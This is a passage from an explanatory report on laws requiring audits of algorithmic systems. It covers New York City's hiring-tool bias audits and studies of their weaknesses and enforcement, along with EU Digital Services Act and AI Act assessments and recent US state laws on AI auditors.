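A stronger argument for audit laws is that they can give auditors access to a private company's records. ProPublica could calculate error rates for COMPAS only because Florida law gave it access to the records. A duty that covers every employer also means that an honest employer is not the only one publishing unfavorable figures.

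Critics reply that a law with weak criteria encourages audit-washing, because it lets a company present a harmful system as officially approved. If the law required auditors to check only precision, the employer in the hiring example could advertise its system as independently audited, and applicants might then trust it more than an unaudited system. New York City's audit law does not require companies to prove that their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist", but Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing the Audits* that news outlets described it that way when it took effect.

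When California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that the state was creating its own regime while national and international standards were still developing. It warned that this could add to regulatory fragmentation (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). If ten states set ten different requirements, a vendor would have to pay for ten audits, and buyers would struggle to compare the results. The Alliance represents companies that would bear these costs, but its concern is valid because, without an agreed standard, each auditor has to decide what counts as a pass.

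### Checking controls and testing outcomes

The laws require two kinds of audit. An audit of internal controls checks whether a company has suitable rules, staff and records, and whether it follows its own procedures. A test of outcomes measures what the system does to people. In the hiring example, a test of outcomes would show the employer's impact ratio of 0.60, but the employer could still pass an audit of controls, just as it could obtain an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

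Whether an audit of outcomes or an audit of controls is more useful depends on the risk. A hiring system makes thousands of similar decisions, so an auditor can count them. An auditor can't count past cases to estimate the chance that a model will help someone build a biological weapon, so an audit for that kind of risk has to rely more on controls. Controls can also apply to later versions of a model, as with a rule that staff must test every update before release, whereas an impact ratio describes only the version that made the decisions. An audit of controls becomes misleading when a company passes it and the public takes it for a test of outcomes.

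### What New York City requires

The best-studied legal duty to audit is New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023. It was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. Under the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), an employer may use an automated tool to screen job applicants or staff seeking promotion only if an independent auditor has tested the tool within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results on its website. The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

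For a tool that selects people, the auditor has to:

1. calculate the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two;
2. work out the impact ratios;
3. count the people left out because their sex or race is unknown.

This is a narrow test of outcomes. The auditor doesn't have to calculate error rates or check whether the tool predicts who will do the job well. The test also doesn't cover age or disability, an omission that Gerchick and colleagues, citing earlier research, attribute partly to industry lobbying.

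Many tools score people instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. This can hide a large gap in who gets interviews. Suppose 310 of group A's 600 applicants and 190 of group B's 400 score above the median. The rates are 0.52 and 0.48, and the impact ratio is 0.92. But if the employer interviews only the top 100, and 80 of them come from group A, the selection rates are 0.13 and 0.05 and the ratio is 0.38.

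A single selection can also change a small group's ratio substantially. In the city's own sample audit, the lowest ratio is 0.79, for Native American women. The tool selected seven of the 17 applicants in that group, and one more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The rules let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids publishing figures that mostly reflect chance, but some of the smallest groups may never appear in an audit.

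The published summary must give the number of applicants, the rates and the ratios, and explain where the data came from. The law sets no minimum ratio. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), it doesn't require employers to take any specific action on the results, though other laws against discrimination still apply. The department enforces the audit law and refers discrimination complaints to the city's human rights commission.

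The auditor must not have helped to build, sell or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. But the employer or vendor chooses the auditor, and the city does not approve auditors. Cen and Alur add that the rules leave much of the method to the auditor, including how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

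### Who escapes the law

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. The city's rules define this as relying on the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other single criterion, or using it to overrule other conclusions.

Suppose an employer gives a tool's score 40% of the weight in its decisions, an interview 30% and a writing test 30%. The tool is covered because its score outweighs every other criterion. If the employer raises the interview to 40% and lowers the writing test to 20%, the tool no longer needs an audit, unless the employer also uses the score to overrule other conclusions. Yet the software and its effect on applicants may have barely changed. Outsiders can't see these weights, and recruiters may not know how much a score influences them.

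In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) studied how employers responded in the first months. In autumn 2023, 155 students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask what the search had missed.

| | Employers | Audit report found | Notice to applicants found |
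|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in the city | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without job openings in the city | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents, but the other 380 did not necessarily break the law. An employer without a report might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law did not cover its tool, or might have withheld its audit. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance" because outsiders can count only the employers that comply. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said that it used automated tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York.

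The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent low-paid work. The students also didn't apply for any jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers sent only to applicants.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.80, but employers had reasons not to publish bad results. The fine for using a tool without a published audit is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.60 could help a plaintiff win a much larger sum. Auditors told the researchers, or colleagues on a companion study, that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Some auditors also thought that many, perhaps most, tools on the market would fail the four-fifths rule.

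Selective publication could easily produce such reassuring figures. Suppose 100 employers each audit one tool, and half of the tools have a ratio below 0.80. If 30 of the 50 employers with higher ratios publish their audits but only two of the others do, 94% of the published audits will show a ratio of at least 0.80. Wright and colleagues cannot show that this happened, although one employer took down a report with ratios below 0.80 before their study began.

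### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues later assembled the largest collection of these audits. They spent hundreds of hours finding 44 reports, published between July 2023 and November 2024, that covered 116 separate audits. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.80.

The two studies counted different things, and the larger one covered a longer period, so this does not necessarily contradict Wright and colleagues' nine out of 386. A full audit reports about 23 ratios, one for each sex, race and combination of the two. If 2.3% of ratios were low and they were scattered at random, about four audits in ten would contain at least one low ratio. The larger study shows that some employers do publish unwelcome figures, which counts in favour of the law.

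Many of the figures were hard to trust, however. Gerchick and colleagues found four main problems.

When there are too few real records, an auditor may use "test data", for which the city sets no requirements. About 16% of the reports used test data. In one case, the auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores will be about equal across groups whatever the real tool does, so the audit contained no information about the tool.

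**Pooled data.** An auditor may combine records from several employers that use the same tool. An employer using the tool for the first time can rely on an audit that contains none of its own decisions. The city's sample audit also merges different jobs, as *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) notes. Suppose 100 people from each group apply for each of two jobs:

| | Selected from group A | Selected from group B | Lower rate divided by higher |
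|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 50 | 30 | 0.60 |
| Office job | 30 | 50 | 0.60 |
| Both jobs together | 80 | 80 | 1.00 |

The tool fails the four-fifths rule for both jobs, against a different group each time, and the pooled audit reports perfect equality.

In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. The city's sample audit, for example, reports a ratio of 0.84 for Black applicants, with 170 selected out of 390, but leaves out 250 people whose sex or race is unknown. If all 250 were Black, the ratio would be 0.51 if the tool had rejected them all and 1.27 if it had selected them all. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such ranges for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.80. That is a worst case, since the missing people are unlikely to all belong to one group. The figure fell to 28% when the researchers assumed that the missing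 people had the same mix of sexes and races as everyone else.

Auditors calculated impact ratios in different ways. The rules divide each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, so no ratio should exceed 1. But 54% of the audits included a ratio above 1, usually because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. For example, a very small group might have a selection rate of 0.60, group A 0.50 and group B 0.42. Group B's ratio is then 0.70 if the auditor includes the small group and 0.84 if not, so the tool passes the four-fifths rule only if the auditor excludes the small group.

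Audits with these faults still led to confident claims. One report based only on test data included a dashboard that showed every result in green. Another auditor declared that tools had "passed", even when the race or sex of most applicants was missing, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. This is the best evidence that the law has helped companies make their systems look better than anyone had shown them to be.

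The same evidence suggests some simple improvements. Employers often posted a new report at the same web address as the old one, which erased the previous year's results. Gerchick and colleagues want the city to keep every audit in one public collection, in a standard format that names the version of the tool. Researchers could then compare audits across tools and years without a long search.

Wright and colleagues would extend the law to any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer claims to use the score. They also suggest a minimum ratio. Introducing the minimum before widening the scope would give employers with bad results another reason to declare their tools out of scope. Protecting employers from lawsuits over the results they publish would encourage honesty, but it would also take away a remedy from people the tools had harmed.

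### How the city has enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the review found that the city mostly waited for complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the responsible department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that in one call, the operator told the supposed victim to complain to the employer.

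The department had also checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, including doubts about auditors' independence, data and methods. Employers that had published no audit were harder to investigate and had even less reason to worry.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Given how few complaints could reach it, and how little outsiders can learn about employers that publish nothing, the absence of evidence proves very little. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it refused to look into why it received so few complaints, or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. (Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI Consulting, sells these audits, and DLA Piper advises employers on them, so both benefit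 when employers expect stricter enforcement.)

Enforcement may become tougher. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, whose priorities include algorithmic decision-making and who has a larger budget, more staff and a research division. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. Additional inspectors could find bad audits and missing reports, but they would have less effect on employers that give a tool's score the same weight as an interview, because those employers are complying with the rules.

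### Yearly audits of large platforms in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act requires companies that run very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the company complies with each of its duties under the Act. These include assessing the serious risks its service creates, such as risks to elections or to children, and taking reasonable steps to reduce them. The European Commission supervises these companies and can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

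Koshiyama and colleagues class audits under the Digital Services Act as needing only process access, meaning documents and checklists, but the Act provides for much more. Article 37 requires platforms to give auditors access to all relevant data and premises and to answer their questions. The Commission's detailed rules also define audit tests to include experiments and checks on algorithmic systems. An auditor could therefore create test accounts to check whether users who turn off personalised recommendations stop receiving them. The classification is easier to defend if Koshiyama and colleagues mean that an auditor can use documents to check compliance with many of the Act's requirements, such as whether the platform carried out its yearly risk assessment.

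The platforms published the first reports in November 2024 and a second round a year later. Several of the first reports reached a negative overall opinion, which at least shows that auditors paid by the platforms were willing to criticise them. But the overall opinion is a poor guide to how well a platform behaves, because failing a single duty makes it negative. If a platform had 50 duties and a 95% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, its chance of avoiding a negative opinion would be only 8%. A platform that missed one deadline could get the same opinion as one that ignored its main risks, so readers have to look at the conclusions on each duty.

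Those conclusions are mostly about whether the platform complied with the Act, and much less about how many people its algorithms harmed. A platform can carry out a thorough risk assessment and still recommend harmful videos. The published reports may also leave out confidential information, so outsiders can't always check the evidence. These audits cover far more of a company's conduct than New York's and give auditors far better access, but they produce fewer numbers that readers can compare across companies.

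### When the AI Act requires an outside assessor

The AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes on the market. Many people assume that "high-risk" means an outside inspection. For most of the sensitive uses the Act lists, including hiring, education and credit scoring, the provider assesses itself. Under this procedure, the vendor of the hiring system would:

1. check that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements;
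2. examine its technical documentation to decide whether the system complies;
3. check that the way it designed the system, and its plan for monitoring the system in use, match the documentation.

It would then sign a declaration of conformity and register the system in an EU database. A substantial change to the system would require a new assessment.

An outside body has to take part in two main situations. If the AI system is part of a product such as a medical device, the assessment follows the existing law for that product, which often requires an outside body for riskier products. For biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, the provider may assess itself only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise it must use a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved for the purpose.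 (For some public uses, such as policing, a public authority takes that role.)

New York's law requires an outside auditor and a published number, but almost no information about how the tool works. The AI Act covers data quality, accuracy, security and human oversight, and regulators can demand the documentation, but an applicant would see no independent test of the hiring system. How informative the self-assessments are will depend on how often the authorities check them.

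These rules do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to the European Parliament's briefing, the rules for the listed sensitive uses will apply from 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027.

The briefing also gives 29 May 2026 as the date Parliament and the Council adopted the regulation. That can't be right, because Parliament announced its final vote (423 to 57, with 174 abstentions) in mid-June. The regulation is dated 8 July in the Official Journal, which published it on 24 July. It entered into force three days later (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

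The delay supports the complaint that lawmakers can impose duties before the standards needed to apply them exist. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for technical standards in May 2023. They missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended one in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. The regulation cites the late standards as a reason for the postponement, along with delays in setting up national authorities and assessment bodies.

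The only finished standard covers how a company manages its work, so a hiring vendor that followed it would still lack an agreed European test for unequal selection rates. If the missing standards don't arrive in time and the Commission provides no substitute, more providers of biometric systems will need an outside assessor.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only bought time. The delay will have been worthwhile if the missing standards are ready by December 2027. The record so far gives some reason for doubt, but the standards bodies were slow even with a legal deadline approaching, so they would probably not have finished sooner without a law.

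### American laws on auditors

California has started by regulating the auditors. *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) describes two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems. AB 1405 sets standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity, and establishes a state register. The register must exist by 1 January 2029, and from that date unregistered people may not carry out the audits the laws cover.

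Both laws define a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. An audit could meet that definition without measuring any impact ratios. The register may still help with a weakness exposed by New York's experience, since New York has no list of approved auditors from which to remove a bad one. OpenAI supported both bills and urged Congress to adopt national safety requirements.

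Illinois has gone further in creating demand for audits. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires major developers of frontier AI to undergo a yearly independent audit. The Transparency Coalition reports that the Act also has rules on auditors' access and on keeping and publishing the results. The Act mainly addresses catastrophic risk, so the audits will reveal little about hiring. Virginia has only ordered a study of how to license auditors, which could lead to a bill in 2027.

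Colorado has moved away from requiring assessments. Its 2024 AI law would have made employers and other users of high-risk systems assess them for discrimination every year, though not through an independent auditor. The legislature postponed that law and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower one, SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law relies on telling people when an automated system affects an important decision, explaining unfavourable results and offering human review. An explanation of one applicant's rejection can't show whether the system rejects some groups more often than others.

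### The federal retreat from disparate-impact cases

New York's law was meant to work partly through other laws. An employer that published a low ratio would risk a federal investigation or a lawsuit, so employers would look for fairer tools. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability, and that September the EEOC told its staff to close the remaining complaints based on it. The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026 and the EEOC's plan to rescind its guidelines continue this policy.

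The retreat means an employer with a bad audit result has less to fear from the federal government, which reduces the pressure to fix the tool but also removes one reason to hide the result. Private plaintiffs, states and the city can still bring cases, so employers' lawyers will probably keep advising caution. There is no good evidence yet on which effect is larger, and a comparison of audits published before and after April 2025 would be hard to interpret without knowing how many employers kept theirs private.

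### The duties compared

The table leaves out Colorado, whose new law does not rely on audits.

| Duty | Who audits | What they measure | What the public sees | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Independent auditor chosen by the employer or vendor | Outcomes: selection or scoring rates and impact ratios by sex and race | Summary of the figures on the employer's website | City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection |
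| EU, Digital Services Act | Independent auditor chosen and paid by the platform | Mostly controls: compliance with each duty, with tests of algorithms where needed | Audit report, without confidential parts | Mainly the European Commission |
| EU, AI Act: hiring and most other listed uses, from December 2027 | The provider itself | Controls and documentation, including the provider's own test results | Declaration of conformity and an entry in the EU database | National authorities |
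| EU, AI Act: some biometric systems from December 2027, some products from August 2028 | Notified body | Quality management and technical documentation, with further tests if needed | Declaration of conformity, but not the full assessment | National authorities |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Independent third party | Mostly controls: how developers manage catastrophic risks | Audit results, under the Act's publication rules | State of Illinois |
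| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Auditors on the state register, from 2029 | Controls needed to comply with state law | Register of auditors | The Government Operations Agency runs the register |
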